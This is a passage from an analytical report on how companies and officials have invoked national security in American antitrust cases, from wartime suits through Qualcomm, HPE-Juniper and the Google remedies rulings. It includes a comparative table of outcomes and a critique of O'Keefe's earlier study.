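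The FTC had a better answer to the claim that no other American company could replace Qualcomm. Koh listed six companies that stopped selling modem chips between 2006 and 2016, including Texas Instruments, Broadcom and Nvidia, and found that Qualcomm's practices had contributed to some of the exits. Intel, the last big American rival, announced in April 2019 that it was giving up 5G modems for phones. If Koh was right, the conduct the departments wanted to leave in place had helped make the country dependent on one supplier. Thurman Arnold made a similar argument in 1941, when he said that monopolies were holding back war production.

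### The stay and the reversal

On 23 August 2019 three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the injunction's terms on licensing rivals, on "no license, no chips" and on renegotiation. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Qualcomm Incorporated* (2019), they did so because there were serious doubts about the legal basis of Koh's ruling, Qualcomm could not easily undo new contracts if it won, and the government was divided about where the public interest lay. The judges noted that the Defense and Energy Departments believed the injunction threatened national security, but did not examine whether the departments were right.

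The Register (2019) thought the disagreement within the government had decided the matter. The Justice Department's dissent did matter, because the judges cited it in doubting that Qualcomm had a duty to license its rivals. The security warning probably mattered less, because the judges had found for Qualcomm on the law and on irreparable harm before they mentioned it.

A different Ninth Circuit panel reversed Koh's judgment on 11 August 2020. Judge Consuelo Callahan held in *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020) that antitrust law did not oblige Qualcomm to license competing chip makers. If Qualcomm had broken its promises to the standards bodies, the remedy was in contract or tort law. She also rejected the surcharge theory, because a phone maker owed Qualcomm the same royalty whichever chip it chose. Apple had already ended its exclusive agreements with Qualcomm, so the court had no agreements left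 to forbid. None of these grounds depended on 5G or China. The FTC decided in March 2021 not to take the case to the Supreme Court.

### What later events say about the four steps

The disputed terms were in force for only three months, so nobody knows what they would have done to Qualcomm over several years. Other events give some evidence about each step.

In 2015 China's antitrust regulator had already taken a milder step to reduce Qualcomm's licensing income, making the company offer cheaper licences for phones made and sold in China. The rates were 5 per cent for phones that supported several standards and 3.5 per cent for some others, applied to only 65 per cent of the phone's price. Qualcomm later offered the same rates for comparable licences elsewhere. According to a presentation to Qualcomm's board cited in Koh's findings, the company avoided deeper cuts by contributing $150 million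 to the Chinese government. In 2018 the American committee that reviews foreign takeovers still considered Qualcomm the leading company in 5G.

Qualcomm's research spending did not closely follow its licence income either. Apple and Huawei withheld royalties during disputes with the company, and its licensing revenue fell from $7.7 billion in 2016 to about $4.6 billion in 2019. Qualcomm still spent more than $5 billion on research in each of those years. However, it could expect to recover some of the royalties, and did when Apple settled in 2019 and Huawei in 2020. A permanent loss might have reduced research spending more.

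The third step, that a weaker Qualcomm would mean a stronger Huawei, has the least support. Qualcomm kept its income and remained a leading supplier of 5G chips, yet by most counts Huawei declared more 5G patents than any other company. Qualcomm also does not make base stations, so protecting it could do little to stop foreign phone companies from buying Huawei's.

Export controls hurt Huawei far more than any antitrust ruling could have. The Commerce Department restricted American sales to Huawei in May 2019, and in 2020 it cut the company off from most advanced chips made with American tools. Huawei's phone sales collapsed, though it returned in 2023 with a 5G phone that used a Chinese-made chip. The United States and several allies addressed fears of espionage directly by keeping Huawei out of their 5G networks.

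### HPE's purchase of Juniper

HPE sells servers and networking equipment to companies and public bodies. In January 2024 it agreed to buy Juniper Networks, another maker of networking equipment, for $14 billion. The Justice Department sued a year later, in the first days of the second Trump administration. It objected to the deal's effect on the US market for wireless networks for large organisations, in which Cisco was first, HPE second and Juniper third.

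Juniper bought the start-up Mist Systems in 2019, and its North American share rose from 1.7 per cent that year to 10.7 per cent in 2024. HPE began a programme called "Beat Mist" to train its staff to compete. These details come from Judge P. Casey Pitts's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026).

Antitrust agencies measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. A merger of firms with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*. The government's expert estimated that HPE and Juniper had a combined share of 26.7 per cent and that their merger would raise the index by 343 points, to 3,874. These figures imply that HPE had about 16 per cent and Juniper 11. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the index above 1,800.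 But the combined share was below 30 per cent, the level at which the Supreme Court has presumed illegality, so the government might have lost at trial.

### The security argument inside the government

In January 2025 HPE hired three advisers with connections in the new administration, including Arthur Schwartz, a lobbyist reported to have ties to the Vice President and the CIA director, John Ratcliffe. On 21 May Schwartz and John Schultz, HPE's chief legal officer, met the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, and then Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy. Schwartz later spoke to Ratcliffe. HPE executives also talked to the chief information officer of the National Security Agency.

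HPE offered to license some of Juniper's software and to invest more than $70 billion in the United States, but the Antitrust Division wanted it to sell Juniper's wireless business, including Mist. At a meeting on 5 June Gail Slater, who ran the Division, rejected the idea that creating national champions would make the country safer. HPE appealed to Slater's superiors because, it later told the court, it worried that the Division "was not taking the national security benefits of the transaction seriously". Attorney General Pam Bondi's chief of staff, Chad Mizelle, handed the negotiations to another senior official, Stanley Woodward, who settled the case on 27 June, less than two weeks before the trial was due to start.

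Reporters learned of the intelligence agencies' role a month later. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) quoted an unnamed security official who called the settlement "critical to countering Huawei and China". Another official said that conversations with intelligence chiefs had convinced Bondi of a strong national interest in not driving allies to Chinese technology. A source told Fortune (2025) that the combined company would be a "bulwark" in markets where selling a complete set of equipment gave Huawei an advantage.

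This was a claim about scale in sales abroad, so it did not address the lawsuit, which concerned buyers in the United States. It also did not explain why HPE needed Juniper's wireless business when it already had a large one, Aruba. Under the Division's proposal, HPE could have kept Aruba, bought Juniper's other products, and still had a full range to sell against Huawei. HPE's best reply was that technical and financial reasons prevented it from separating the overlapping businesses. The states that later opposed the settlement did not seriously contest this.

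It is hard to tell how much the Huawei argument changed the outcome. The government had a risky case, and HPE's lobbyists were pressing the same officials on other grounds. At the least, the argument gave HPE a reason to appeal to officials above the Antitrust Division.

### The settlement and the dismissed officials

HPE had to sell Instant On, a line of wireless products aimed mainly at small businesses, and license the source code of Mist's AI software to another company. The sale was a small structural remedy, since Instant On had 0.1 per cent of the market at issue. The settlement dropped HPE's investment pledge and an offer to hold prices for a year.

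Schultz had emailed the Department a draft of the document in which the government explains a settlement to the public. William Rinner, the Division's head of merger enforcement, testified that the Department removed the draft's promise about prices but made no other significant changes. AT&T had done something similar in 1953, when it wrote the Defense Secretary's letter about Western Electric.

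In July 2025 the Department dismissed Rinner and Alford for "insubordination". Alford, who had returned to the Division as Slater's deputy, said publicly that officials were resolving cases through political connections. He testified that Slater told him that Mike Davis, one of HPE's advisers, had threatened on a call to destroy her job if she did not approve the settlement. Slater left in February 2026. TechTarget noted that both dismissed men had worked under Trump in his first term. They were also associated with opposite sides of the Qualcomm dispute. Rinner's name is on the Justice Department's 2019 statement supporting Qualcomm, and the FTC had cited Alford's speech against it.

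### The Tunney Act review

Twelve states and the District of Columbia joined the case in November 2025 to argue that the settlement was not in the public interest. Pitts let them question officials and HPE's executives, and most of what the public knows about the lobbying comes from that evidence.

On 12 August 2026 Pitts approved the settlement. He found that HPE had broken the Tunney Act by failing to disclose its contacts with the CIA, the Pentagon and other security officials. HPE had argued that those conversations were not about the settlement, but the Act covers any communication "concerning or relevant to" it. The Justice Department had also broken the Act by telling the public that a trial was the only alternative it had considered. Pitts did not reject the settlement over these violations, because the states had since brought the facts to light.

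The order did not rely on the national security argument that had reportedly persuaded the Attorney General. Pitts discussed the security officials only in recounting the lobbying and the disclosure violations. He wrote that the record contained no evidence of wider effects on the public from the settlement, apart from the states' concerns about backroom dealing.

Pitts approved the settlement because he thought the alternative might be worse. If he refused, the government could drop the suit, as it had dropped its case against IBM in 1982, and the merger would go ahead with no conditions. He accepted that the merger might lessen competition but thought the remedies would help a little. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval* described this as approval under duress. Legal experts quoted in the Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper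 ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) asked whether the Tunney Act could still restrain the Justice Department. Pitts left the states free to challenge the merger themselves.

### How the two claims compare

The claim about Qualcomm was much more specific. Named officials signed it under penalty of perjury, set out each step of the argument, identified the products and standards at risk, and said that the critical period was the next two years. Because it was public, the FTC could attack it within two days, and researchers can still compare it with Qualcomm's accounts and Huawei's sales. Its main weakness was that it gave no figure for the lost income or research.

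The officials who supported HPE made their case in private, and the public learned of it from anonymous sources after the settlement. Those accounts did not name the countries where HPE would win business from Huawei or the products it would sell there. The intelligence agencies may have had good classified reasons for supporting HPE, but the Antitrust Division's lawyers were preparing for trial during the decisive talks, and opponents had no document to answer.

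HPE completed the purchase in July 2025, so it is too early to say whether the claim was correct. The obvious test is whether HPE gains sales from Huawei in countries that allow both to compete. The Division disputed HPE's purchase of Juniper's wireless business but had been willing to let it buy most of the company, so a gain would support the security argument only if it depended on HPE keeping the wireless business.

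## From Microsoft to Google: breakups proposed and refused

The American government has not broken up a large technology company since the Bell System. It came closest in June 2000, when Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for Windows and one for the rest of its software. He had found that Microsoft illegally protected its monopoly in PC operating systems. Microsoft appealed, and the order never took effect.

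### Microsoft and the attacks of 11 September

In June 2001 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the central finding against Microsoft but threw out the order to break up the company. The case went to a new judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly. On 28 September she ordered both sides into intensive settlement talks, citing the recent attacks on New York and Washington as a reason to end the case quickly. On 2 November the Justice Department and Microsoft announced a settlement that restricted the company's conduct but did not break it up.

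On 6 September, five days before the attacks, the Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek to break up Microsoft, saying it wanted faster relief for consumers. The attacks therefore did not save the company from a breakup. Kollar-Kotelly's remark may have hurried the settlement and weakened its terms, which nine states refused to accept. But she was talking about the state of the country, not about any defence work at Microsoft.

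In its Microsoft opinion, the appeals court told judges to order divestiture "only with great caution" and to require clearer proof that the illegal conduct had created or preserved the monopoly. Google's lawyers relied on that opinion two decades later.

### The proposed sale of Chrome

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the same Washington trial court as Kollar-Kotelly, ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in internet search and in the text advertisements beside the results. Google paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers more than $26 billion in 2021 to make its search engine the default. The contracts kept rivals from getting the queries they needed to improve their own search engines.

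The Justice Department and a group of states asked Mehta to make Google sell Chrome, its web browser. Chrome uses Google as its default search engine and accounts for about 20 per cent of American searches. The plaintiffs also wanted a fallback order that could make Google sell the Android operating system if competition had not recovered after five years.

Google made two different security arguments against these plans. In court it argued that a sale would make Chrome less safe for its users. Parisa Tabriz, the executive in charge of Chrome, testified that the browser relied on Google's engineers and private software to sign users in, store their data and protect them from attack. She feared a sale would leave a browser that had "regressed in quality and security". Jason Nieh, a computer scientist who testified for Google, thought a buyer would find the infrastructure behind Chrome hard,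 if not impossible, to rebuild. This was an integration claim, but it concerned consumers' cybersecurity, not defence.

Google told the Antitrust Division early in 2025 that the penalties would harm the economy and national security, according to an opinion article in The Washington Times (2025) by Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer. Davis added that the company offered no specifics. He was relaying a Bloomberg report about the meeting, and his description is not neutral because he wanted Google broken up. He was also one of HPE's advisers in the Juniper deal. Google made a similar case in public before the court hearing, saying that the government's proposals would hold back American technology in a race with China.

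The plea did not change the government's main demand, and the Justice Department still asked for the sale of Chrome at the April 2025 hearing. In March it had dropped a proposal that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, citing the risk of unintended consequences in that market.

### Cybersecurity and sensitive data in the search ruling

Mehta refused to order either sale on 2 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) gives these reasons for keeping Chrome with Google:

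- The plaintiffs had not shown that conduct remedies would fail without a sale.
- Google owed much of its success to lawful causes, such as a better search engine. The link between its illegal contracts and its dominance was therefore too weak to meet the appeals court's 2001 test.
- Google had not used its ownership of Chrome to break the law. More than 80 per cent of the browser's users were outside the United States, although the case concerned only the American market.
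- Chrome did not run as a separate business, so selling it would be "incredibly messy and highly risky".

Mehta mentioned cybersecurity only when discussing how hard a sale of Chrome would be. He listed it among the services Chrome gets from Google, along with data storage and staff functions such as finance, and doubted that a buyer could replace them all without making the browser worse. He treated cybersecurity as one aspect of the browser's quality and did not mention China or national defence in his reasons.

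The ruling on Android suggests that the legal objections would have been enough on their own. Mehta rejected the proposed Android sale in about a page, without mentioning security. His legal reasons were similar, and he added that the plaintiffs had offered no evidence that a sale was feasible.

Google's evidence about Chrome was still better than the Defense Department's evidence about the Bell System in 1981, because the plaintiffs could cross-examine Google's witnesses and call their own, while nobody in government had been able to check AT&T's data. The plaintiffs argued that Google could make the missing services available to a new owner, which Mehta called "a big 'if'". No sale took place, so nobody knows how much worse or less safe an independent Chrome would have been.

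As a separate remedy, Mehta ordered Google to give qualified competitors some information from its index of web pages and some records of what users searched for and clicked on. Google objected that this would expose private information. Mehta agreed that the danger was real, because a search about a rare disease from someone in a small town might identify the person even without a name. He ordered the sharing anyway because privacy experts for both sides thought Google could do it safely if it first used techniques such as adding random noise to the data. He left the details to a technical committee.

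The safeguards could also make the data much less useful. When Google disclosed search data under a European law, its privacy filters removed 99 per cent of the queries.

National security did affect who could receive the data. Both sides agreed that a qualified competitor must pose no risk to American national security, meet data security standards and accept regular audits. They disagreed about whether competitors should have to prove this again every year. The plaintiffs called annual recertification red tape, but Mehta sided with Google in a second opinion on 5 December (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2025), reasoning that an audit might uncover misuse only after the damage was done. The condition resembles the 1956 decree's security limits on Bell's manufacturing drawings, which also let the government deal with the risk without giving up the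 remedy.

### Payments, AI rivals and the appeals

Mehta also refused to ban Google's payments for default placement, although the plaintiffs considered a ban another core remedy. Their economist, Tasneem Chipty, estimated that a ban could move as much as 31 per cent of searches to competitors, compared with about 7 per cent for a sale of Chrome. Mehta found the larger figure too speculative. He also feared that losing the money would hurt phone makers and might put Mozilla, the developer of the Firefox browser, out of business.

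One reason he gave was that the market might correct itself. AI companies were attracting hundreds of billions of dollars and had begun to threaten traditional search, so he thought courts should be cautious about disadvantaging Google in that contest. He did not argue that the country needed a large Google, though his reasoning can sound like a claim about scale. The competitors he had in mind were mostly American, including OpenAI and Perplexity.

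Both sides have appealed. Federal and state enforcers want the D.C. Circuit to uphold the finding of monopoly but reverse the decision on default payments (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states argue that Google could otherwise use the proceeds of its past conduct to buy future defaults (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the whole judgment overturned, arguing that it simply competed on the merits (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the court to hear the case as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

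### The advertising technology case

Google also runs much of the software that sells advertising space on other companies' websites. Publishers use its ad server, DFP, to decide which advertisement fills each space, and its exchange, AdX, to auction the space to advertisers. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, in Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for both products and illegally tied them together.

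The government asked that Google sell AdX, publish the code that DFP uses to make the final choice of advertisement, and sell the rest of DFP if competition did not recover. The Justice Department argued that only structural changes would end the monopolies. Google's internal studies, disclosed at trial, gave this argument some support by showing that the company had itself considered shutting down AdX and releasing the code, according to PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026).

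On 2 September 2026, a year to the day after Mehta's ruling, Brinkema rejected all three. She called divestiture "neither realistic nor needed", in words quoted by TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*, a critical account of the ruling, sets out her reasoning:

- A breakup would be complex and would require a great deal of work from Google.
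- Rules on sharing data and connecting with competitors' products could do the same job.
- Courts had not used divestiture to remedy illegal tying.
- The government had not lined up a buyer for AdX.
- AI might disrupt the market for advertisements on websites.

Brinkema also thought that conduct remedies would take effect sooner, because appeals could delay a breakup for years, AdExchanger reported. She had raised this point at closing arguments in November 2025.

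Some of these reasons are weaker than others. Potential buyers testified that they were interested but could not commit before examining the business, which is normal in any acquisition. The European Commission also concluded in 2025 that conduct rules would be insufficient for Google's advertising business, because Google had repeatedly changed its practices while keeping their effects. Brinkema's point about delay is stronger, and Google noted in its brief that the government's own chief economist had testified that well-designed and enforced conduct rules would make a divestiture unnecessary.

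None of the reasons that Montoya reports concerns national security, and Google's statement in Axios' *Google won't be forced to break up its ads business* (2026) welcomed the ruling as good for small businesses. The best evidence that security played little part in the ruling comes from Pearl (2026), who wants it to count for more. Pearl directs a technology programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and argues in *National Security Cannot Be an Afterthought in Antitrust Enforcement* that security officials should assess such cases before the government acts. According to a summary on a Chinese business site, Huxiu's *谷歌反垄断案背后* (2026), he complains that Brinkema considered competition and consumers but not strategic consequences. He acknowledges that Mehta considered cybersecurity and sensitive data, but says nobody assessed the effect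 on competition with China.

Google must now let competing exchanges connect to DFP on the same terms as its own exchange, AdX, and it may not favour AdX when it places advertisers' bids. The rules will last six years. The Justice Department's *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google* (2026) presented them as a victory, but officials left open an appeal against the refusal to break up the business, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Google has said since April 2025 that it will appeal against the monopoly finding.

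### Whether a breakup would help China

Federal enforcers have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. They still have monopoly trials ahead against Amazon and Apple. The third failure was the FTC's attempt to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025, largely because TikTok had become a serious competitor.

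That ruling bears on Facebook's 2019 warning that Chinese companies would dominate if the government broke it up. Facebook stayed whole, and TikTok, owned by a Chinese company, still became one of its main rivals. TikTok might have grown even faster against a divided Facebook, but keeping the company together did not prevent the Chinese competition its executives had warned about.

In *The Antitrust Threat to National Security* (2019), Jon Bateman, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, makes the scale claim more specific with two examples. The first is JEDI, a cloud computing system that the Pentagon was planning for use on the battlefield. Only Amazon and Microsoft qualified to bid, which he attributes to their resources. The second is surveillance. American law can compel companies to hand over data about suspected foreign agents, so a popular American service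 is a valuable source of intelligence. He argues that smaller companies would lose foreign users to Chinese services that American courts cannot reach, and that each would see less of what a suspect does online.

The Pentagon's later purchases partly support him. It cancelled JEDI in 2021 and divided the replacement the next year among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The number of qualified suppliers had grown from two to four, all of them very large. But the Pentagon needed a large cloud business, which does not have to share an owner with an online shop or a search engine. The leading proposals at the time were to undo mergers and to separate online marketplaces from the companies' own products sold on them. Amazon could have done both without splitting up its data centres.

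The intelligence argument depends on foreign users leaving. If they stayed, both halves of a divided company would still have to obey the surveillance law, and analysts would have the extra work of combining their data. Bateman doesn't estimate how many users would leave. He also concedes that the large companies have damaged security themselves, for instance by letting terrorists recruit on social media. He wants remedies tailored to protect security rather than immunity for the companies.

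William Reinsch, also of CSIS, goes further in *The Wrath of Khan*, a column named after Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC. He argues that breaking up successful firms is a mistake when China is trying to overtake them. New competitors take years to grow, he says, and foreign rivals will take the business in the meantime. He writes that today "hurting Apple helps Huawei", and thinks earlier breakups were safer because the pieces of Standard Oil and AT&T competed mainly with each other.

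The history supports Reinsch less than he suggests. When the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911, the company already faced Royal Dutch Shell and Russian oil abroad. Foreign competition was also a concern before the AT&T breakup, when the Commerce Department made nearly the same argument about Japan.

His claim about Apple and Huawei is plausible in China, where the two companies sell competing phones, but it fits the Google cases much less well. The companies that wanted Google's search data were Microsoft, Yahoo, DuckDuckGo and American AI developers, so if a remedy had taken some American searches from Google, most would have gone to other American firms. The greater risk was abroad, where most Chrome users live and a worse browser might have lost users to foreign products. Mehta found that a sale would probably make Chrome worse, but nobody showed that Chinese companies would benefit.

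### Whether concentration weakens security

In *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech* (2020), the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman argues that the biggest American technology companies do not compete with China on behalf of the United States, because many of them do business there. Apple made its phones in China and moved its Chinese customers' cloud data to a local partner. Microsoft built a version of Windows for the Chinese government, and Google worked on a censored search engine. Since Chinese policy requires companies to share technology with the armed forces, he thinks such work may strengthen China's military. He also argues that Beijing gains leverage when a few large companies depend on Chinese sales, whereas in a more divided industry some firms would choose to stay out of China.

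The business ties were well documented, but their link to company size is weaker. Facebook, one of the largest companies, did not operate in China because officials there had blocked it. Grindr, one of Sitaraman's own examples of the danger, was a small dating app whose purchase by a Chinese company worried American regulators. He considers whether many small companies with thin profits would need the Chinese market more than a few rich ones would, but dismisses the possibility because the existing giants are so keen to expand there. Their keenness does not show that small companies want Chinese customers any less. If Apple had been broken up, an independent iPhone company would still have had its factories in China.

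Sitaraman also argues that concentration reduces innovation and leaves the armed forces dependent on a few suppliers. Laskai and Foster likewise argue that concentration itself weakens security. The record on defence suppliers and rocket launches supports them.

Mehta's opinion offers some support in consumer technology. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that investors regarded internet search as Silicon Valley's "biggest no fly zone". Nadella had an interest in the case because Microsoft is Google's main rival in search, but Mehta separately found that Google's contracts had discouraged new companies from entering the market.

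There is also evidence that monopolies can support innovation. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017, while the company was profiting from its search monopoly. Bell Labs invented the transistor while it was part of a telephone monopoly. In both cases, other companies did much to turn the invention into new products.

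## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Companies and government departments have made at least eighteen security claims in American antitrust disputes since 1942, including Google's warning about China. In the table, "propaganda" means a warning that the accusation itself would do harm abroad. "Untestable" usually means that the trial or remedy never happened, so the predicted harm could not occur.

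| Case | Who made the claim | Kind | Prediction | Prevailed | Borne out | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime suits, 1942–45 | War and Navy Departments, after contractors complained | Disruption | Trials would slow war production | Yes | Untestable | The government put off the trials |
| Synthetic rubber, 1942 | Standard Oil | Disruption | A suit would disrupt war work | Partly | Untestable | The company settled without a trial |
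| Oil cartel report, 1952 | Truman's security advisers | Propaganda | Publication would greatly help Soviet propaganda | No | No | Only a few Soviet articles and broadcasts followed |
| Oil cartel prosecution, 1953 | State, Defense and Interior Departments | Propaganda | A criminal case would help Soviet propaganda and spread nationalisation | Yes | Untestable | Truman chose a civil suit |
| Oil for Europe, 1951–56 | State and Interior Departments, later the Office of Defense Mobilization | Coordination | Joint planning would keep Europe supplied | Yes | Partly | Europe got through, but Britain and France rationed petrol during the Suez crisis |
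| United Fruit, 1953–58 | The company, then the State Department | Propaganda | A suit would damage American business in Guatemala | Partly | No | United Fruit got its land back and stayed until 1972 |
| Western Electric, 1952 | AT&T, through the Defense Secretary | Disruption | A trial would take executives away from defence work | Partly | Untestable | The case hardly moved during the Korean War |
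| Western Electric, 1953 | AT&T, in a letter that the Defense Secretary signed | Integration | Separation would wreck the organisation behind vital defence projects | Yes | Untestable | AT&T kept its factories until 1996 |
| Bell System, 1981–82 | Defense Department, with AT&T's help | Integration | Joint planning would disappear, and service would become slower and dearer | No, apart from a safeguard | Partly | Delays and costs rose, but joint planning continued |
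| IBM, 1952 or 1969 suit | IBM, by a secondary account | Probably scale | Action against IBM would harm the national interest | No | Untestable | Neither suit broke up the company |
| Alliant and Olin, 1992 | The two companies | Integration | Without a merger, tank ammunition might run short | No | No | No shortage followed |
| Defence mergers, 1993–97 | Defense Department | Cost saving | Seven mergers would save a net $3.3 billion by 2000 | Yes | Partly | Contractors' costs fell, but auditors could not trace all the savings into prices |
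| United Launch Alliance (ULA), 2006 | Defense Department | Integration | A joint workforce would launch more reliably | Yes | Partly | Launches were reliable, but the workforces barely mixed |
| Qualcomm, 2019 | Justice, Defense and Energy Departments | Scale | Lower royalties would help Huawei lead in 5G | Partly | Untestable | The disputed terms applied for only three months |
| Facebook, 2019 | Facebook | Scale | Chinese companies would dominate after a breakup | No | Untestable | A judge ruled for the company on other grounds |
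| HPE and Juniper, 2025 | HPE and intelligence officials | Scale | The merged company would win sales from Huawei | Partly | Untestable so far | The merger closed only in July 2025 |
| Google's Chrome browser, 2025 | Google | Integration | Chrome would be less secure under a new owner | Partly | Untestable | The judge refused to order a sale |
| Google and China, 2025 | Google | Scale | The remedies would hold America back in a race with China | No | Untestable | The judge ordered no breakup, for other reasons |

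Six claims prevailed, six prevailed in part and six failed. No prediction came wholly true, although the forecast that ULA would be reliable came close. Four came partly true, three were wrong, and eleven cannot be tested.

The three successful warnings of harm, from the wartime departments, the opponents of a criminal oil case and AT&T in 1953, cannot be tested. In the cases of oil for Europe, defence mergers and ULA, supporters promised a benefit from letting companies cooperate or merge. The companies then did so, which made it possible to check for the benefit. All three promises came partly true, though nobody knows how much of the benefit would have come anyway.

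### O'Keefe's study of eleven cases

O'Keefe made a similar comparison in 2020. He searched books, articles and court decisions for American antitrust cases with a substantial discussion of national security, which he defined to include foreign policy. His eleven cases begin in 1916, when prosecutors used the Sherman Act against German agents who had organised strikes and planned bombings to stop arms shipments. They end with the Pentagon's 2015 request for its own power over defence mergers.

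He coded each case on five questions:

- Did the security concern and the antitrust charge involve the same conduct?
- Did the government sue or threaten to sue, or did it hold back?
- Is there evidence that the President took part?
- Did security and economic considerations point to opposite decisions?
- If they did, which side won?

In four cases the two considerations broadly agreed. The rubber cartel, for example, harmed both competition and the war effort. The other seven were conflicts:

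| Conflict | Winner, as O'Keefe coded it | President involved |
|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific railroad (1943) | Security | Yes |
| Oil cartel (1952) | Security, generally | Yes |
| United Fruit (1953) | Security, generally | Yes |
| Uranium cartel (1972) | Security, speculatively | No, speculatively |
| AT&T (1974) | Economics | Yes |
| Laker Airways (1984) | Security | Yes |
| Pentagon's merger proposal (2015) | Economics | No |

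Security concerns outweighed economic ones in all four conflicts that began between 1940 and 1972, but the reverse was true in two of the three that began later. O'Keefe attributes the change mainly to the Chicago school, a group of economists and lawyers who argued that antitrust law should serve consumers by keeping markets efficient. Their views gained influence in the late 1970s. He adds that the end of the Cold War may have made security seem less pressing.

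He also found that the President played a part in five of the seven conflicts. The security side won four of those five. The exception was AT&T, where Reagan mostly let William Baxter, the head of the Antitrust Division, carry on.

### Problems with the count

O'Keefe says that so few cases leave a great deal of uncertainty. He found that both economic victories came among the last three of the seven cases. If the date of a case had no effect on who won, this pattern would still appear by chance one time in seven, because 3 of the 21 ways to place two victories among seven cases put both in the last three.

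Some of O'Keefe's coding is also doubtful. The uranium case concerned a cartel that producers in Canada, Australia, France and South Africa formed with their governments' support. The Justice Department charged only an American member, Gulf Oil, which paid a $40,000 fine. Two historians of the case suspected that Canada and the State Department had pressed for leniency, but the Justice Department denied taking orders from State. O'Keefe counts the case as a victory for security, though he labels it speculative.

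In 2015 the Pentagon proposed a new law to stop more mergers. This was not an antitrust case, so the proposal's defeat is little evidence of whether a company can use security arguments to escape enforcement. Excluding it leaves two later conflicts, AT&T and Laker, which had opposite outcomes.

O'Keefe also treats more than 300 defence mergers as one case without a general conflict, which obscures Alliant's attempted merger, where the companies' security argument failed. His list omits three cases where the security argument prevailed: the Western Electric suit, ULA, and the 2013 merger of the rocket-engine makers Aerojet and Rocketdyne. Adding these four cases gives the security argument five wins and no losses in the earlier period, and three wins and three losses in the later one.

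The trend therefore holds in a weaker form. Security arguments once prevailed in nearly every known conflict with antitrust enforcement and have since prevailed in about half. In all three later cases where they succeeded, officials rather than courts made the decision, by halting an investigation, settling or declining to sue. This only partly fits the Chicago explanation, because economic reasoning has limited judges more than officials in what they may consider.

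### Events since 2019

Before the Qualcomm appeal ended, O'Keefe wrote that the Ninth Circuit had apparently accepted the government's security concerns when it paused the order. Another panel of that court later decided the case on antitrust law alone. The judges in the two Google cases also based their remedies on competition and practicality.

Officials have considered security in several recent antitrust matters. The Justice Department opposed the FTC in its case against Qualcomm in 2019 on security grounds, and its leaders reportedly gave weight to competition with Huawei when they settled with HPE in 2025. Security also played a role in the FTC's review of a deal between IonQ, a quantum-computing company, and the chip manufacturer SkyWater, according to the law-firm article *FTC IonQ Review Unearths A Divide In Vertical Merger Remedy*. *National Security and Competition Policy* (Surnow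 2026), a report for the think tank CSIS, observes that policymakers of both parties now discuss antitrust as a security issue.

Since 2019, O'Keefe's trend has continued in the courts but partly reversed in the executive branch. He had written that the trend might reverse if security regained the importance it had in the twentieth century.

### Independent users and companies

A claim should be more persuasive when it comes from an independent user of the capability, such as the armed forces, than when the company drafts it. All six successful claims had a department's formal support. Facebook's and Alliant's claims had none and failed.

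A department's support for a company is not always independent of that company. AT&T drafted the Defense Secretary's 1953 letter, and the claim in it succeeded. In 1981 Defense Secretary Weinberger expressed a view that his department had held for decades, and he lost. The outcomes may have differed because Attorney General Brownell already wanted to settle in 1953, while Baxter was determined to continue the case.

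Users seem to have been more accurate than companies, at least about matters they knew first-hand. In 1982 the Defense Department correctly predicted that ordering and repairing lines would take longer, though the year before it had been wrong about whether separate telephone companies would plan together. An Army engineer's estimate also cast doubt on the delay that Alliant and Olin had forecast.

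Users can still misjudge their own interests, as the Pentagon's later change of mind about mergers suggests. The country had six qualified suppliers of solid rocket motors in the 1990s and now has two, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Closing the Strategic Capital Gap*. The users' good record is also based on very few cases. Truman's advisers, who had no commercial stake, were wrong about Soviet propaganda.

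### Specific and general claims

Specific claims did not reliably do better than general ones. The Defense Department's detailed letter about ULA succeeded, but so did the vague letter about Western Electric. Alliant and Olin gave a figure in months and lost, partly because the judge could compare it with other estimates. HPE's supporters named no country or product. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2025) said only that American companies "need scale to compete effectively" with Huawei and other foreign rivals.

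Some of this depends on who hears the argument. A judge hears from both sides, so opponents can attack a precise claim, while a vague one gives the judge little to rely on. An official who meets only the company may never hear the counterargument. But vague claims can also fail in private, as when Google's general plea about China did not persuade the Justice Department.

Specific claims are much easier to check later. Auditors could compare the Pentagon's forecast of savings from mergers with its accounts, but they couldn't do the same for a phrase such as "the national interest". Another paper for the OECD calls this difficulty "definitional elasticity". Countries often don't define national security clearly or consistently, and the term now covers supply chains, infrastructure and cybersecurity as well as weapons.

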